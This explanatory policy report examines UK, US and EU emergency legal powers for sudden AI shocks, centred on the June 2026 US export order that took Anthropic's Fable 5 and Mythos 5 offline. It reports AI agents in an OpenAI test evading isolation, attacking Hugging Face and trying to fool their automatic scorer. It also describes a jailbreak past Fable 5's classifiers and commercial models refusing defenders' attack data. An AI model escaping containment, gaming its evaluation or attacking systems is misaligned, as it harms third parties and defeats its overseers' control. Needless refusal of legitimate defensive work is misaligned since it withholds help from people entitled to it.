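# Emergency legal powers for sudden AI disruption in the UK, the US and the EU

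## What is emergency legal authority, and what AI shocks might call for it?

Emergency legal authority is the law that lets a government act faster, or with more force, than ordinary procedure allows. Governments have used it to close borders and shops, take control of companies, freeze assets and spend money that no budget had set aside. Most of this law is older than modern AI, and its drafters had wars, epidemics, floods, terrorism and failing banks in mind. A government that wanted emergency powers to deal with a sudden AI shock would have to use these laws, at least at first. The UK, for example, had no AI-specific legislation, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate. Regulators there apply general law to AI wherever people use it.

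A minister who thinks an AI system is dangerous can order it shut down only if the law gives them that power. A company that receives an order with no legal basis can ignore it or ask a court to strike it down. Courts apply this rule strictly, even when the government has a strong political case. After British voters chose to leave the EU in 2016, ministers planned to start the formal process themselves. The UK Supreme Court held that they needed legislation first, as Public Law for Everyone's *European Union (Notification of Withdrawal) Bill* (2017) recounts, and the government then had to hurry a bill through Parliament. The US Supreme Court similarly ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. EU institutions are even more limited, because they have only the powers that member states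 have given them by treaty.

Legal authority also matters to the company that receives the order. A cloud provider that suddenly disconnects customers may be breaking its contracts with them. If it acted under a lawful order, it has a much stronger defence if they sue.

### Five routes to acting fast

An emergency power becomes available only when a stated emergency exists or when someone with authority declares one. The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in all or part of the country, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. These powers tend to be broad, so legislatures usually attach conditions and short time limits to them.

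Standing powers are part of ordinary law, and officials can use them whenever the legal conditions are met. In a crisis, they can matter more than dedicated emergency statutes. According to a Lords committee report on Covid-19, ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and instead imposed England's lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. But standing powers help only if existing law already covers the problem. Ministers also needed a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, because the older health law was too narrow to change how public bodies and services ran, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*.

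Delegated legislation is rules that ministers or agencies make under authority from a legislature. It overlaps with the two kinds of power just described, since ministers often use a power by making rules under it. The English lockdowns, for example, were delegated legislation under a standing power. A government can instead issue a direction, a binding order to a named company or regulator, which can be quicker because it needs only one recipient. In June 2026, a US order against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took two AI models offline within hours.

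Some measures are poorly suited to delegated legislation, however urgent the need. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) says that major policy belongs in an Act of Parliament, and that ministers should not use delegated powers to introduce taxes or create criminal offences. A court would not enforce the committee's standards as such, but they indicate where a government acting quickly should expect resistance.

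Fast-track legislation is a new statute that goes through all the normal stages on a compressed timetable. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists the usual gaps between stages as about four weeks in the House of Commons, then two clear weekends, two waits of 14 days and three sitting days in the House of Lords. Together these come to more than two months, not counting the debates. Parliament can remove nearly all of this wait. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it returned from recess to deal with the threatened closure of a steelworks at Scunthorpe. The record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that the Lords agreed to the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill without amendment and the King gave his assent the same day.

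A British government can sometimes get a new power about as fast as it can use an old one. To do this, it needs a majority in the Commons, which gives it control of the timetable there. It also needs the consent of the Lords, where it has no built-in majority and a standing order normally forbids taking more than two stages of a bill in one day. Neither a US president nor the European Commission can plan on getting a law passed in a day, because the president often faces a Congress at least partly controlled by the other party, and the Commission has no majority of its own.

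The last route is a voluntary request from officials, which needs no legal authority. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the Trump administration had asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption, after the companies told the National Security Agency that they were progressing faster than expected. VandeHei likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause. Officials can make a request within minutes, and it can cover things that no statute mentions. But a company can decline it, and the public may not learn of it for months.

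### The checks on fast action

Every legal route is subject to some combination of the same few checks, and that combination largely determines how useful the power is in a crisis and how dangerous it would be if misused.

A trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before an official may use a power. Floods and epidemics have reasonably settled triggers, based on measures such as river levels and case counts, but AI has almost none. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that the UK government commissioned, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should set off an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs to watch for. Chatham House, the London policy institute, wants governments to define trigger conditions in advance, so that powers to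 demand data and impose temporary restrictions come into force automatically. Automatic triggers save time, but a badly drawn one could activate powers on a false alarm or miss an unforeseen event, and the risk of drawing one badly is high when there is so little agreement on warning signs.

Necessity and proportionality limit what an official may do once the trigger exists. A measure must be needed to meet the danger, and the burdens it imposes must be reasonable relative to the harm it prevents. An order to disconnect one data centre that hosts a dangerous system would pass these tests far more easily than an order to disconnect every data centre in the country.

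Legislators can approve a rule before or after it takes effect. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) distinguishes three UK procedures. Under the draft affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the rule before it starts. Under the made affirmative procedure, the rule starts at once but lapses unless both Houses approve it within a set time. Under the negative procedure, the rule stands unless either House votes against it. Governments tend to use the made affirmative procedure in emergencies, which means people may have been living under a rule for weeks before Parliament votes on it. Individual directions often don't require even this later vote. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* argued that the 2025 steel Act contained "disguised legislation" that ministers could use without parliamentary scrutiny.

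A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In its standards, the Constitution Committee calls for one in every fast-tracked bill, or an explanation of why there is none, and says a government should not fast-track changes it means to be permanent. The aim is to let the legislature decide again once the panic has passed. The steel Act, passed in one day, was still in force in June 2026, fourteen months after that Saturday sitting. MPs were then considering its repeal as part of a larger bill to nationalise steel companies, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*.

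Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government act was lawful. It usually comes after the act, although a judge can suspend an order while the case is pending. If an order takes effect within hours, a court is therefore more likely to limit how long the damage lasts than to prevent it. A voluntary request is harder to challenge in court because the company arguably agreed to it.

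The law may also require a state to pay compensation when it takes property or stops a business from operating, and the 2026 steel bill has clauses on this. Compensation would be awkward after an AI shutdown, because the losses would fall on the developer and on every hospital, bank or small firm that had built its work around the system.

### A security shock: AI agents in essential services

Later sections test the law against two scenarios, and the first has a partial precedent. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running internal tests of how well its AI agents could hack. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers with little human direction.) OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200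 of them managed to communicate anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. No human directed the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

These figures are estimates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or data.

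For emergency law, the dates of the Hugging Face attack matter more than the damage. The attack began around 11 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, told law enforcement, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, still not knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate and begin stopping the test runs, and that on 20 July it connected its own agents to the break-in. OpenAI said so publicly the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner.

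For about nine days, nobody knew which developer was responsible, so a power to order the developer to stop its model would have been of little use. A power to make every large AI company check its own systems and report back might have revealed the source earlier. Chatham House's list of crisis powers includes rapid demands for data, and what happened in July is a good reason to have them ready alongside any power to order a shutdown.

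Hugging Face's response also bears on proportionality. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. An order that took many AI models offline during an attack could therefore deprive defenders of the AI they rely on. It might not reach the attackers if they were running a downloaded model on their own machines.

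The security scenario goes well beyond what happened in July. AI agents spread through the computers that run essential services such as hospitals, water, electricity and payments. At first nobody knows who built the agents or who launched them, if anyone did. Copies run on rented machines in several countries. Disconnecting the affected systems would interrupt services that people need that day.

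The House of Lords Library's January briefing reported agreement among experts that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. The July incident doesn't quite refute that, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it noticed them, but by then they had operated for more than a week outside the controls built to contain them. In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, and the letter was mostly about human attackers using AI tools. But in the first hours of such an attack, a government could not tell whether a person was behind it, so its legal position would be much the same as if an AI system had escaped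 human control.

### An economic shock: layoffs and a market fall

In the economic scenario, employers in many industries lay off staff within a few weeks because AI can do the work, while investors sell the shares and debt of AI companies and of the firms that build their data centres. This has not happened. The evidence on AI and jobs is mixed so far, and AI borrowing poses real financial risks but has not caused a panic.

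AI could replace workers without making its owners rich. Cheaper competitors could take the profits, customers who have lost their wages could stop spending, and a company that borrowed heavily to build data centres can fail even if the technology works. The scenario is meant to test the law, and the analysis does not depend on its being probable.

The two scenarios raise different legal problems. In the security scenario, a government needs particular people to stop doing something, or to disconnect something, within hours. The legal questions are who may give the order, to whom, on what evidence, and how soon a court can lift it. The economic scenario has no obvious target for an order because it consists of thousands of separate decisions to dismiss staff or sell shares, nearly all of them lawful. There may also be no single event that the law could specify as a trigger for emergency powers.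 Switching off the AI systems probably wouldn't bring the jobs back quickly and could well deepen the market fall.

Households and lenders would mostly need money, and legislatures closely guard their control over public money. A minister with the right power can order a company to disconnect a data centre tonight, but usually cannot create a wage subsidy and start paying it that quickly unless an existing scheme can stretch to cover it or the legislature votes the funds. Central banks can lend quickly under existing powers, but they lend to financial institutions and do not replace wages. A sunset date is also much harder to keep to for income support, which would have to continue for months, than for a disconnection order, which can end when the danger does.

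These categories overlap somewhat. An attack on payment systems would call for orders but also leave people short of cash, and a market panic can call for orders too, such as a halt to trading.

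## How did a US order take two AI models offline within hours in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a standing power over exports to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. By about 10pm, Anthropic was switching both off for every customer worldwide. Nobody had declared an emergency, and Congress had not passed a law on AI models for this purpose. An order in the security scenario would have to work about this fast, so the case is a useful test of how far an older law can be applied to AI models.

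The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same underlying system. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the company gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic had added classifiers to Fable 5, the public version. These smaller AI systems monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that such safeguards fail.

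### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within two days of its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the government heard about it. Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

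Accounts of Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official described hours of talks early that day in which officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1pm Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but refusing to elaborate. The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. According to the Politico reporting that Nolan summarised, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

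At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm, less than five hours after the letter and nine hours after the 1pm call. The 90-minute deadline came from that call, when officials seem to have had no legal order behind them and Anthropic could still refuse, although people abroad later described the deadline as part of the order.

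### Reasons given and withheld

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick cited officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He gave no facts to support this fear, but threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic understood from what officials had told it that the letter was about a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

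Most of the government's explanation reached the public through the press and social media. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* cited an official who said that another company's jailbreak had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

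These accounts could all be true, but each would require a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better filter and could search for accounts linked to China, but it could do little to secure the government's computers. The letter did not specify which problem mattered, so the company had to find out in negotiations what would get the order lifted.

Anthropic also disputed how serious the flaw was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but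 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, offered little to counter its account when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department.

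### How export law reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with possible military uses. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These set out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and users. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

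Sharing technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the US. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents, but it generally applies to other foreign nationals, even if they have worked in the US for years.

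BIS usually has to publish a rule to change the regulations for everyone, but it can avoid that delay by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off and that this one had gone through no interagency review.

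The legal basis of the June letter is public because Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before.

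Neither provision fits the order well. The military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order applied equally to civilians in countries outside that set, such as Canada. The section of the Act that contains the power over emerging technology also sets out an interagency and public notice process, and two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had first followed it. Their letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what criteria he would use to lift the restriction. He had set no end date. The controls were to last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

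### Is using a chatbot an export?

The largest legal doubt is what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the possibilities, one of which is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Weights fit the legal idea of technology well, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, and ordinary users receive only the model's answers. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected few people beyond Anthropic's foreign staff.

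The models' answers might themselves count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop something the regulations already control, such as tools for cyberattacks. Under that theory, the regulations would cover some answers to some users. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular kinds of output.

The remaining issue is access, where a person abroad types a question and gets a reply. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies had relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending in June, and the House's decision to pass it suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

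Commerce could reply that access can leak some of the technology, because a rival can put an enormous number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo.

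Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the order had a plausible legal framework. The published text makes that view harder to defend for ordinary users' access, though the case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights is still reasonable. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic did more than the law required. But a company is unlikely to dispute the meaning of "export" on a Friday night when its managers could face prison, so the order took effect about as quickly as it would have if its legal basis had been sound.

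### What a court could do about it

The 2018 Act makes such orders hard to challenge. It exempts decisions made under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public consultation and that let people sue an agency for acting arbitrarily. Challengers can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials plainly exceeded their powers, but few succeed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Commerce Department's blacklisting of a Xinjiang textile company that had argued the department had gone beyond the Act.

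Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion, a US company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. One of its arguments was that no existing export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so there was nothing left for an injunction to suspend. Legion's argument about access was strong enough that it might have won, but the courts did nothing to shorten the shutdown.

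### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter allowed US citizens in the United States to keep using Fable 5, so it did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) also notes. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by its own count hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Knowing users' locations would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston was also a foreign national. Many people also reached the model through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that their internal tools and automated agents might be sending requests to the model without anyone choosing to.

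Officials had asked by phone for both models to be taken offline, and they got that result through a law that gives Commerce no general power over what Americans use within the US. Whether they foresaw this is unclear. They could not count on the same result again, because it depended on how Anthropic happened to run its accounts. A developer that had checked its users' passports could have fully complied with the letter and kept serving Americans. This would be a serious gap in the security scenario, since the agents might well be running on American machines under an American's account. Law firms are now telling companies to identify which of their staff are foreign nationals, so a future order of this kind may well take less offline.

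Rozenshtein pointed out that the order's ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers best placed to repair the flaw.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily from then on. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained restricted. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days.

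By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Steptoe, a law firm, describes these promises as conditions of the model's return, while Anthropic presents them as partly a continuation of existing work. After the controls were lifted, the company was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, in the US and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

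President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary scheme under which companies can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines to join the scheme now has to consider that it might receive a similar letter.

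### Speed and its price

The main argument for the order is speed. The shutdown came roughly a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, far sooner than the government could have published a rule. If the jailbreak had opened up everything Mythos 5 could do, each day of debate would have given attackers another day to use it. The government had also tried persuasion first. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, and critics such as the security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said the company could hardly complain when a government believed it. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

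But a mistaken order would have taken effect just as quickly, and the available evidence suggests that this one was at least excessive. Withdrawing Fable 5 took a tool away from defenders, and it did little to hinder attackers if a freely available Chinese model could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment, which, if true, makes the sudden reversal harder to justify.

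The thin reasons given for the order also invited suspicion about its motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and officials said they had no plans to restrict other companies' models. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the court dispute. A published standard that applied to every developer would have given outsiders some way to check that denial. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

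The order may also do longer-term harm. Amazon told Anthropic about a flaw, and within days Anthropic had lost its best product. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government as a result. Any government managing a real incident would need that openness. July's attack on Hugging Face, for example, took nine days to trace.

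### The view from allied capitals

Foreign users had no say in the order and almost no warning. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure that they control. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The politicians were mostly worried that the next order might cover a model that their public services had relied on for a year.

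The House of Lords discussed the matter on Tuesday 16 June, while both models were still offline. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one peer's complaint that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to "100% control". Another peer defended the US government, saying that it had acted urgently on a security flaw with the legislation it had, and that American companies had lost the models too. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, predicted another shutdown and asked the UK government to fund a British model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions.

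The minister could offer little that would have restored access. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, and she said the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware, but neither the testing nor the investment gave the UK any say over a US licence. One peer asked whether ministers had sought confirmation that the US would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister replied that the government was in touch with the US government, and that it was not for her to talk about US export decisions.

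## What else can a US president order without a new law?

Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. In the security scenario, a president would need a more dependable power to make a US company stop running a model for users in the United States. No statute expressly grants that power, and the president cannot simply claim it, as Truman found when he seized the steel mills. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo from before Donald Trump's second term, examined existing powers over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and concluded that they could not support a full system of tracking and licensing. But a shutdown lasting a few days needs a much narrower legal basis than a permanent licensing system, so the same statutes may still authorize one.

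### Declaring a national emergency

Many of a president's emergency powers depend on his declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act itself contains almost none of these powers, which are spread across well over a hundred other provisions. The president must name the powers he intends to use, publish the declaration and send it to Congress. Congress did not define "national emergency", so in practice the president decides whether uncontrolled AI agents in hospital networks or a sudden wave of layoffs would qualify. Judges rarely question that decision, but they do examine whether the power he uses authorizes his action.

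A president can declare an emergency quickly, but Congress finds it very hard to end one. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents usually do. For more than four decades, they kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional. Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

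In 2019 both houses of Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution. If a president declared an AI emergency and refused to end it, Congress would therefore need to override a veto, attach conditions to money the president needs, or wait for the courts to act.

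Even after declaring an emergency, the president can close a business only under one of the statutes that the declaration unlocks. Two of these statutes come up most often in discussions of AI.

### Powers over foreign threats and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These orders take effect at once, and anyone who wilfully violates them faces up to 20 years in prison.

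IEEPA would work well if officials knew that a foreign intelligence service had launched the agents. The Treasury could sanction the people responsible, and American cloud companies would have to stop renting machines to them. But in the first hours of the scenario, nobody knows who launched the agents. If they had escaped from a test at an American company, as they did in July, the threat would have no foreign source.

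Another obstacle is that there must be a foreign interest in the property. The Treasury reads "interest" broadly, so government lawyers might point to an AI company's foreign investors or customers. A court could accept this argument for an order about those investors or customers. It would be much less likely to accept it for an order to stop serving Americans, because the same argument would let the president control almost any large company with a foreign shareholder.

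Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from IEEPA, whatever their format. When Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under the Act in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, largely because they thought this exemption probably covered users' posts. A chatbot's answers also seem to be information. The government could reply that an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network is not publishing anything. That argument seems to support an order limited to agents much better than one that also stops people from asking the model ordinary questions.

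In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court had to decide whether a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them, so its ruling did not affect the express powers to block and prohibit transactions, which a shutdown order would rely on. But some justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that a president has a power of vast economic or political significance. Any company fighting an order to switch off a widely used model would cite that doctrine.

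The Institute for Law & AI listed IEEPA among the more promising powers for overseeing frontier models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) briefly dismissed it as a basis for making US companies submit their models for government review, saying that courts would probably reject such a stretched reading. The two assessments differ partly because the institute deliberately included any power that might contribute to oversight, even partially. For an order about a US company's service to US users, Ball and Frazier's view is more convincing.

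Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which commentators have sometimes called an "internet kill switch", gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications. The president can close or take control of radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency. For wire communications, which would include the cables that carry internet traffic, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The president can then close "any facility or station for wire communication", and the government must pay the owners just compensation.

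Section 706 has the advantage of covering domestic companies even if they have no foreign customer or investor. But an attack by AI agents of unknown origin may not count as a threat of war, and a data centre that computes answers may not count as a facility for wire communication, even though cables connect it to its users. Closing a data centre would also cut off every other customer whose systems run there, possibly including the hospitals under attack. Ball and Frazier thought this Act an equally poor basis for reviewing AI models, and the institute put it in its less promising group.

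### The Defense Production Act

Two administrations have turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA) when they wanted something from AI companies. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could get steel and other supplies ahead of civilian buyers. The president can use it without declaring an emergency, and needs only to judge that an order will promote "the national defense", a phrase Congress has repeatedly widened. According to the Institute for Law & AI, official guidance says agencies can use the Act's main powers to respond to cyberattacks as well as terrorism, pandemics and disasters.

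Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its powers to compel companies. One of these, the priorities power, lets the government require a company to fill government orders before any others. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that an AI company would have to give the government first access to the same product that other customers get. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. In an emergency, the regulations let them give a company as little as six hours to accept or reject an order.

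Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War, the government used this language to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The statute protects a company that obeys from damages claims, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a cloud provider ordered to disconnect a customer would have little reason to fear being sued for it.

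None of this expressly covers stopping a product, but the government could do so indirectly by placing a priority order for so much of a company's computing power that too little was left to run the model. The Institute for Law & AI described two related ideas: allocating scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, and ordering a company to put other work ahead of developing a dangerous model. It called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thought it unlikely. A priority order would also be clumsy in a crisis, because the government would have to pay for the computers, the company might free up capacity by cutting off a different product, and copies of the agents could keep running elsewhere.

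Accounts differ on when a government last used the allocation power. The institute's memo put the last use before the end of the Cold War, while Rozenshtein wrote that both Trump and Biden drew on Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. In at least one clear pandemic example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation order in April 2020 that stopped companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The order is a helpful precedent for using the Act to forbid something, but FEMA was keeping the masks for American hospitals rather than trying to keep a product away from everyone.

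### Demanding information from AI companies

Title VII of the Act may be more useful than Title I in the first days of a security shock. Section 705 lets the president obtain information needed to administer the Act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey companies in industries that matter to defence about what they make and where their supplies come from.

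President Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how these were protected, and on the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. By late January 2024 the department had begun collecting these reports. Some Republicans and technology lobbyists called this an abuse of the Act, partly because they saw no emergency and thought the Act was for boosting production. The Institute for Law & AI found these arguments legally dubious, but acknowledged that a continuing duty to report in peacetime was unusual, since earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed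 the reporting requirement.

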